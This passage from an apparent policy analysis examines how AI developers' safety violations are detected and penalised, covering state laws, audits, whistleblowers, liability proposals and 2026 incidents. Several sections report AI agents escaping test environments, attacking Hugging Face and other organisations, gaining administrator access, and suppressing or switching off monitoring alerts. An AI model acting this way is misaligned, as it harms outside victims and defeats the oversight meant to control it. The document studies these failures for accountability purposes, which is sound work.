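The low cap also gives developers less reason to report incidents. At a 19.6% chance of a penalty, staying silent about an incident in California costs a developer $196,000 on average, which may be less than it could lose from the investigations, lawsuits and bad press that might follow a report. California and New York make reporting less risky by exempting incident reports from public-records laws. They publish only anonymised yearly totals, so other developers learn little about what went wrong or whether the state responded.

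Europe's definition is also unclear, because its drafters wrote it for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it to general-purpose models, as LawAI explains. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. According to LawAI, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that only damages data might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but not about an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry.

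LawAI suggests that regulators could presume that companies that report themselves acted in good faith, or protect them from sanctions altogether, as aviation regulators do. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis supports reducing penalties for companies that self-report. But complete protection would also remove the penalty for the carelessness that caused an incident, so it makes more sense for near misses than for skipped tests.

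### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Internal models often run with fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, and may be able to read the company's code or start new training runs, for example. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal, and found three weaknesses in how they treat such models.

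One weakness of these laws is their limited coverage of internal use. The California and New York laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger a public safety report. The developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could describe months of daily use as research. In Europe, Kwon and Casper think most internal models would fall under the AI Act once a company builds them into a working system, because a passage in the Act's preamble treats such a model as placed on the market. LawAI considers the Act's application to purely internal models less certain.

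Reports can also fall behind the models they cover. Internal models can change every day, while the state laws require reports every three months. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the developer's own criteria classify each change as minor, the developer doesn't have to report sooner. In California, a developer can choose a different reporting schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the state office has to agree to the change.

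The remaining weakness is that the state knows little about internal models. Customers complain about a public model, researchers test it and competitors study it, but none of them can see an internal one, so the state learns only what the developer tells it. The quarterly filings are summaries that omit the underlying test results, and neither state law provides a way to check them. California has no register of developers. New York requires large developers to register, so it will at least know which companies it oversees, though not what models they run. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), an amount that a developer with $70 billion of annual revenue earns in less than half a second.

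Kwon and Casper studied the wording of the laws, not how developers behave, so their paper can't show how often developers have exploited these gaps. Some developers may report more than they must, but the laws give them a reason not to. SB 53 requires a summary of any internal-use assessment a developer carries out, and LawAI observes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. This is the problem Arlen describes, of a company that prefers not to look for problems. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and giving the state powers to demand records, take testimony and examine the systems involved. California's governor has already asked state agencies, by executive order, to recommend changes to the definition of a reportable incident.

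Even strong powers can fail if the authority doesn't know where to use them. The federal proposal would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its penalties apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody, and officials would have to find out that an internal model existed before they could demand these materials for it.

### Audits in Illinois

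From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, although two other California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern AI auditors and outside verification.

Under the version of the bill that passed the Illinois Senate, the auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier-model safety and access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of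 receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state.

The Illinois rules forbid the crudest forms of bias but let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform there. An auditor on a fixed fee can still hope to be hired again next year. The rules include neither the random assignment nor the independent re-checks that Gujarat introduced. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make the auditor's work harder to check later.

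Suppose the audits work well anyway and, as in the earlier example, raise the invented firm's detection probability from 19.6% to 31.4%. At the $1 million cap for a first violation, the expected sanction rises from $196,000 to $314,000, against a gain of $200 million. The higher chance of a fine therefore adds almost no deterrence, though the audit can still matter if its published findings drive away customers or help victims in court.

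RAISE Act 2.0 would combine yearly audits with higher fines and have the state license the examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the company's researchers to judge its claims critically. The state could revoke a dishonest examiner's licence, but the same threat did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The requirement that a senior officer certify the company's filings may do more, since it gives one person a reason to ask whether the tests took place.

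### Whistleblowers

If a developer skips tests on an internal model, an employee may be the only realistic way for regulators to find out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. The employee can sue, and only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

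The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who learns that nobody ran the final tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Amendments also removed contractors, so an outside tester could be left unprotected.

New York went further in the same direction. Cooley reports that the amended RAISE Act lost its whole section on employee protection, which had covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. The attorney general, Letitia James, has nevertheless asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq. New York's general labour law protects many people who do so, but a researcher with a lot of unvested stock may not find that reassuring. Even so, a developer thinking about skipping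 its tests can't be sure that nobody who knows will use the portal.

Connecticut's law relies mainly on this source of detection. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the law as a narrower approach based on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

### Who will do the work

New York is putting the most effort into enforcement. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists the unit's other priorities, which include data privacy, digital scams and online safety, so the unit will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and more familiar cases.

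DIGIT, a separate office within the state's financial regulator, will receive the reports. Developers fund it through a levy, which protects its budget from other demands on the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could give the state the technical staff that a law office usually lacks. However, a framework review checks whether a company's promises are sensible without checking whether the company has kept them.

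In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue. The state has already taken OpenAI to court, so developers can't assume that it won't sue. But SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. If a developer files a short and plain statement that leaves out the important part, the attorney general has to rely on general investigative powers.

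The European Commission has the strongest formal powers to detect violations. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, including through its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. What it learns from its first information requests will depend on whether its staff know what to ask for. For example, it might discover skipped tests by requesting "all safety evaluations of the released version", but probably not by requesting a description of the company's testing policy.

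### The case against heavier rules

Opponents of higher penalties can point out that the duties are vague. A developer can't be sure when internal use becomes "extensive" or what makes a change to a model "substantial". If fines of $3 million a day accrued while a company and the state argued over what a word means, they would punish honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations. California and New York limit this danger by exempting misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but the exemption also makes real violations harder to prove.

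Higher fines could also encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. States penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, and a more specific framework can be broken in more ways. For example, "We test the final version of every model for two weeks" is easier to enforce than "we conduct appropriate testing", which is close to meaningless. Developers can also rewrite a commitment they no longer want, as long as they publish the change with a justification within 30 days. New York guards against vagueness slightly better than California because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. If states raise fines without also setting minimum standards, developers could comply fully with frameworks that commit them to less.

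Compliance costs are easy to exaggerate for the largest companies. If an audit cost $5 million (a hypothetical figure), a developer with $70 billion of revenue would spend less than 0.01% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 1%. People who understand frontier models are probably scarcer than money, and those who write or check reports could be doing safety research instead. Different deadlines in each state add some work with little benefit. A federal law could replace the separate rules, but Tam notes that the proposals in Congress have not passed.

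Mistakes would do the most harm under the power to limit computing resources. A wrongful $1 million fine hurts a large developer little, but a wrongful limit on training could delay a useful model by months, and the state would be relying on technical evidence that experts dispute. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason for strict conditions and quick appeals when officials restrict training. It is a much weaker reason to oppose large fines for a company that knowingly lied about its tests, since that violation doesn't depend on any vague term and an honest developer can easily avoid it.

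## How AI incidents of 2026 came to light, and what followed

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, for about two and a half days in July. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer largely on its own.) The agents came from OpenAI's own research environment, but according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

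### From incident to disclosure

The table covers four incidents whose dates are known well enough to calculate the delays.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others learned | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by its own account | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic suspended some tests and training |
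| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI or an outside party, after the Hugging Face attack | By September | Australian government, in September | California cited it in a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Training pause, subpoena, lawsuit |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | By 25 September | Wider pause |

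Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days after it began. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and then moved to contain them, according to its technical report. The attack had been over for a week by then. OpenAI announced the incident the next day (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

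The other break-ins took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's three breaches happened during faulty evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest became public 91 to 120 days after it happened. The Australian government learned of the June incident after 63 to 121 days. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days, according to the Press Trust of India, but by then the company was searching for this kind of behaviour.

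Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The publicity about OpenAI may have led Anthropic to look through its own records, as firms in the EPA survey reviewed their compliance programmes after hearing of someone else's penalty, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Meta has also said that it found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Google confirmed an incident after a press report.

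### What California alleges

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, 128 days after the attack began, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

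Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company in fact deliberately left out or removed safeguards from its experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

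The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state has to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of the testing, and it argues that the harm is greater. Bonta also objects that everyone with a computer connected to the internet has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. In economic terms, he is describing expected harm that falls on outsiders, like the invented firm's $500 million.

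OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others were not necessarily attacks of that kind. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, and an agent could escape its test environment without damaging anything. Some may still have been serious. In one incident, according to the California Attorney General's Office, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

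OpenAI responds that California is singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

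The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have given those briefings without handing over its logs.

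This dispute concerns the later steps in detection. The public already knows that the attack happened and whose agents carried it out, but the state still has to prove that OpenAI's precautions were unlawfully poor, and OpenAI has most of the evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could prevent this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta has also asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office and has accused OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety.

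### What the state could win

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found both companies responsible and counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If OpenAI's revenue is $70 billion a year, an uncertain figure that Axios reported, the company takes in the amount of that penalty in three minutes. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as a violation, the penalty would be $3.5 million.

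The penalty could become large only if the court counted violations by something far more numerous, such as the customers who relied on a misleading statement. At $5,000 per violation for the two defendants together, 40,000 violations would match the $200 million that the hypothetical firm saves by skipping its tests, and about 204,000 would reach the $1.02 billion needed to deter it at a detection probability of 19.6%. OpenAI has far more customers than that, so a penalty that large is arithmetically possible. But it would depend on how a judge counts violations, which no developer could have predicted when deciding how carefully to monitor its agents.

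The state also wants *disgorgement*, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This may be the most expensive part of the case, but by Bentham's rule it is too little to deter a firm on its own. With a 19.6% chance of detection, the invented firm would expect to return $39 million of its $200 million gain. Canceling the gain would take a penalty of about $820 million on top of disgorgement. It is also hard to say how much a company gained by monitoring an unreleased model too loosely. The gain might be the salaries it saved, or the extra weeks of sales from finishing the next model sooner, which could be worth many times more.

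The injunction may matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. Complying would cost OpenAI money every year, and the state would have a specific order to enforce. Myrow thinks such an order could also send a signal to rival developers. Fines on paper mills seem to have had that effect, but those mills had broken rules that were already precise. Other developers could learn little from an order that fits only OpenAI's systems.

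### Where SB 53 comes in

Neither of Bonta's two claims is brought under SB 53. The caption of the complaint cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair-competition claim.

The wording of the laws suggests several reasons for this choice. A break-in that exposes data without hurting anybody can fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 53 is also less than a year old, while Bonta's allegations about misleading safety promises go back further. And the older statutes let him seek restitution, disgorged profits and a court order together, without showing that anyone faced a "catastrophic" risk as SB 53 defines it. But the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, and a ruling under the general statutes would do little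 to clarify for developers what that duty requires.

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws (Fortune, 2026).

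The allegation remains unproven, but it is the closest case here to the skipped tests. It concerns an omission, and the group raised it within days of the release, without waiting for an accident. Outsiders could do this because OpenAI had published both its commitments and its risk rating. SB 53 may therefore help people notice violations even when its penalties are too small to deter them. But this works only when a broken promise is visible in public documents, which it would not be if a company skipped the tests and wrote its safety report as if it had run them.

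### Other investigations

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating the industry as a whole. Myrow says the inquiry followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the inquiry isn't an example of an incident leading to enforcement, although the attack may have changed what the FTC asks about. Myrow also warns that such investigations can take years.

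Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. This takes little effort and protects the evidence if any of them decides to sue. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other vulnerable users. The people affected in those cases, or their families, can often describe what happened, whereas people affected by an agent escaping from a test seldom can.

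No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK described the case in November. So far, the authorities have mainly responded by asking for information. California claims it isn't getting enough, which is one of the issues the court will have to decide.

### Who detects the most?

Developers have found more of the known incidents than outsiders have. OpenAI's list of more than 80 losses of control is longer than any list compiled by outsiders, and Anthropic and Meta say they found their own cases. But developers have an advantage in this count, because only they can see most of what happens in a test. A better measure is how often they notice serious incidents, and OpenAI missed the most damaging attack while it was happening.

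Victims notice attacks that disrupt them but may miss quieter ones. Hugging Face runs a large technical platform and had the skill and motive to investigate. A small organisation might never learn that an agent had copied its data, or might blame an ordinary criminal. Even when a victim notices an attack, somebody has to trace it to a developer, which in July happened about four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

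Journalists and watchdogs brought few of the known cases to light. They depend on published documents or on people inside a company who are willing to talk. But they can reveal what a developer has found and not disclosed, as the press report on Google may have done.

No regulator was the first to notice any of these incidents, but regulators have been more useful at a later stage. The figure of 80 became public because OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, which put it in a complaint. A state that can't watch the tests can still find out how many failures a company has recorded, so it is valuable to require companies to keep records that an authority can later demand.

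None of these cases has yet produced a fine, so they can't be used to estimate the detection probability, p. They concern the first step, noticing, and to some extent the second, tracing. They have not yet reached proof and a penalty, the steps that the paper-mill study suggests may matter most.

### The incidents nobody found

Any count of known incidents leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which are unlikely to resemble the rest. People will eventually notice an attack by hundreds of agents on a well-known company, but they may miss a single agent that reads a file it shouldn't and then returns to its task.

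There is reason to think that developers miss some incidents. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted, after the attack, that it had not been monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In early October the company reported that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Derek B. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a monitor fails in the same situations in which an agent misbehaves, the log will omit much of the misbehaviour it is meant to record.

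Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from a record by comparing two independent lists. Biologists do the same with fish when they mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose a developer has recorded 80 incidents and outside researchers, working separately, find 10 (the 10 and the overlaps below are invented). If 8 of those 10 are on the developer's list, the developer is probably recording about 80% of incidents, and the true total is around 100. If only 4 are on the list, the estimates become 40% and around 200.

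The estimate will probably be too low, because both sides seem likely to find the same conspicuous incidents. It would still be far more useful to the state than the count of 80, but calculating it requires the full list, so Bonta has a practical reason to insist on details of every incident, including the trivial ones.

The selection problem also makes it unfair to rank developers by the number of incidents they report. A company that reports 80 may be more careless than one that reports three, or it may have looked harder. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because if every large developer has the same problem, the one that has found and disclosed the most cases will look the worst.

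### Will the lawsuit discourage disclosure?

California's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary. Other developers could conclude that the safest policy is to publish nothing. Theory suggests lower penalties for firms that report themselves, but a lawsuit based on a firm's own reports appears to penalize reporting.

How strong this effect is depends on the chance that an incident will come out anyway. Imagine that disclosing an incident costs a developer $10 million in legal fees and lost business, while having somebody else expose it would cost $100 million. The developer does better to disclose whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10%. If lawsuits raise the cost of disclosure to $30 million, it will disclose only when that chance is above 30%. (All these figures are invented.)

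The change makes no difference for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the victim knew and had already gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The cases at risk of going unreported are those with no outside victim, such as agents breaking into the developer's own systems, where the chance of exposure might be 5% or 15%. These cases are also the hardest for regulators to discover themselves, and they may give the earliest warning of a worse incident.

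But Bonta accuses OpenAI of careless testing, misleading promises and withholding information from his investigators, so the suit does not punish the company merely for disclosing. If he had not sued because OpenAI had published a report, any developer could escape the consequences of an attack by publishing one after the victim had raised the alarm. By treating the alleged withholding as a separate grievance, he also raises the penalty for silence, not only the penalty for disclosure. In the example, if a company that concealed an incident had to pay $300 million when exposed instead of $100 million, the threshold would fall back from 30% to 10%.

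The effect on other companies will depend on how the case ends. Developers will have a reason to report incidents if the court or a settlement treats those that OpenAI reported first more leniently than those it withheld. If each of the 80 incidents is simply counted as a violation, developers will have a reason to keep worse records. The penalty in that case would be $400,000 by the simplest count, which is too small to worry a developer much. Its main concerns would be legal costs, bad publicity and court orders.

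Anthropic and OpenAI both kept disclosing incidents in September, after California had announced its investigation. That is mildly reassuring, but the lawsuit came later. A fall in disclosures would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers had become more secretive or that their agents were escaping less often.

### Pauses and shelved releases

The developers' own reactions have probably cost them more than any fine they face. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1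 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Nobody has published the cost of these decisions, but even a small loss of revenue from a delay would exceed the fines. Two weeks of revenue at $70 billion a year is about $2.7 billion. If the August pause eventually cost OpenAI 1% of that, it lost about $27 million, which is 67 times the $400,000 penalty and 27 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

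However, a developer can keep selling its existing models while it pauses training. News reports put OpenAI's yearly revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. Both figures are uncertain, but they give no sign that the August pause hurt the company in the short run. Most of a delayed model's revenue may also just arrive later, unless a competitor wins the customers first. If several developers slow down at once, as some did in 2026, each loses less.

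A pause can deter better than a fine that costs a company the same amount, because a pause needs no proof in court. If the invented firm paused whenever somebody noticed its violation, a pause costing $400 million would cancel its gain, while a fine would have to be $1.02 billion. But the developer decides whether to pause. OpenAI stopped training while it was under intense public attention and investigators were asking questions. A company that finds a problem nobody else knows about can carry on, and it will be more tempted to do so the more a pause would cost.

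The shelved release similarly complicates the case for testing. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model, and lost a product launch as a result. A firm that skips its tests saves their cost and avoids learning something that might delay the release. Suppose the invented firm's tests had a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would cost it $1 billion in lost sales. Its gain from skipping them would rise from $200 million to $300 million, and the fine needed to deter it would rise from $1.02 billion to about $1.53 billion. OpenAI ran its tests anyway and, if the report is right, acted on them, so it must have had reasons other than the statutory fine. It may have feared another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, or been concerned about what the model might do.

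## Models and proposals for combining liability and audits for AI developers

Regulators were not the first to notice any of the main AI incidents of 2026, and most proposals for controlling AI developers rely on hired auditors, insurers or injured people's lawyers for detection instead. A fine, a lawsuit and an insurance premium that would each fail to deter the hypothetical firm alone can deter it together if an auditor finds the skipped tests about half the time and reports them. Much of the disagreement is about whether auditors and insurers would be good enough at detection.

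### Paying private regulators to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates a market of private regulators, an idea Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government licenses the regulators and sets their targets, and each AI company has to hire one. A careful regulator spends money on good tests and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one spends nothing and catches no unsafe companies. Companies see how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to take precautions.

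The companies are racing for a prize. In the paper's main example, a company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. By the paper's formulas, two safe companies earn about 49 units each and two reckless ones about 30, so both do better if both are safe. But a safe company with a reckless rival loses the race and ends up with −1 units. A careful regulator changes this by slowing any reckless company it catches to half the safe speed. The safe company can then expect about 39 units, compared with at most 25 if it were reckless too.

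The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a *bounty*, it pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units and careful testing costs 1 unit.

| | Companies always safe | Companies always reckless | Companies safe only under a careful regulator |
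| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty, careful regulator | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, lax regulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant incentive, lax regulator | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, careful testing is never profitable for a regulator. A bigger bounty wouldn't help for long. Above about 1.67 units, it would cover the cost of catching companies that are always reckless, but those companies would learn to act safely whenever a careful regulator was watching. With nobody left to catch, the regulator would stop testing, and the recklessness would return. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator profits even when it catches nobody. This isn't entirely stable either, because once every company is safe regardless of which kind of regulator it faces, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so some regulators become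 lax.

In one version of the simulation by Bova and colleagues, a detection rate of about 0.6 did best. A higher rate deters more, but they count it as a loss when a regulator slows down a company whose risks are small compared with the benefit of getting the technology sooner. At 0.6, companies switched to safety at roughly the point where society would want them to. This result assumes a penalty that halves a company's speed, and a lower detection rate would need a heavier penalty. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, overregulation no longer mattered much and higher detection rates became easier to justify. Nearly all of the invented firm's risk falls on outsiders, so the best detection rate for it could be higher than 0.6.

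The same assumption affects the paper's preference for private regulators over a government one. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred all the recklessness that society would want to prevent, but it also slowed companies that society would have left alone. Private regulators avoided this because they gave up when companies ignored them, which is a poor response if the victims are strangers.

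The simulation leaves out collusion, and Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to regulators they thought would be lenient. The vigilant incentive also works only if the government can independently find what a private regulator missed. The government would therefore still need some capable inspectors of its own, although private regulation was meant partly to reduce that need.

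### Safety along the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees.

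If an authority sets a minimum level of safety and enforces it, total investment rises or stays the same. It stays the same if companies already meet the minimum. Fines for accidents also raise investment, with diminishing returns. When the agencies do the extra training themselves, the amount they do is proportional to

b^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent and β describes how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, doubling b raises training by about 41% and cuts accidents by about 29%. Very strict rules can backfire by driving agencies to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy notes that an earlier model with one provider and one customer found that weak rules could backfire too, by reducing investment, which doesn't happen here.

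The result about audits is of limited use for the invented firm. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and fines large enough to make everyone comply, so the model can't show how good an audit has to be. The model also excludes catastrophic risk, so it is better evidence about a chatbot's everyday mistakes than about an attack on a power company.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable disasters

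Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely mainly on lawsuits. On the website Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers take risks with other people's safety.

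Current American law makes it hard to hold AI developers liable, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless, and courts don't treat a decision not to build the model as a reasonable precaution. Weil would apply strict liability, as courts already do to some abnormally dangerous activities. A harder problem is that a developer couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

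His solution is to make developers pay for the risk of a disaster when something smaller goes wrong. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The deception suggests that the developer had released a system it didn't properly control. If releasing it carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would pay punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, on top of compensation to the patients. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* divides the total among the victims with this formula:

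S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one victim's share, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect. C_P is that victim's loss, and C_T is the total expected loss for which victims could collect. The last fraction compares E_P with the average, E_A. It is high when the precautions that would have protected this victim would also have done a lot to prevent the disaster.

The invented firm can pay only $3 billion of a $100 billion accident. If it skips the tests, N is 1.5% of the other $97 billion, or about $1.46 billion. Suppose its model also causes $50 million of lesser damage, $10 million of it to one victim. She would receive a fifth of the punitive damages, about $291 million, or half that if her injury were only half as relevant as the average one. If the firm had run the tests, N would have been $970 million. Testing would therefore save the firm $485 million in punitive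 damages, well over the $200 million the tests cost.

But this assumes that the smaller accident happens. Weil suggests that a court could estimate C_T from the harm the model had actually done. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 20%, testing would then save the firm an average of $97 million (20% of $485 million), and the firm would skip the tests. If the court instead used the loss expected in advance, C_T would be a fifth as large and the award five times as large, about $7.3 billion without the tests and $4.85 billion with them. Either award would take the firm's whole $3 billion, so the prospect of punitive damages would give it no reason to test unless testing also made the smaller accident less likely.

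Weil accepts that his framework would work poorly if the people in charge expected few such warnings. He also acknowledges that a developer might concentrate on preventing embarrassing small accidents while neglecting large ones, which is why his formula gives so much weight to relevance. To estimate relevance and N, Weil proposes using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, judged by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. This could give developers a financial interest in reassuring test results, so lawsuits would need trustworthy testers nearly as much as regulation does.

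Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil argues that courts have the power to change both rules, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to do so.

### Can insurers tell who is careful?

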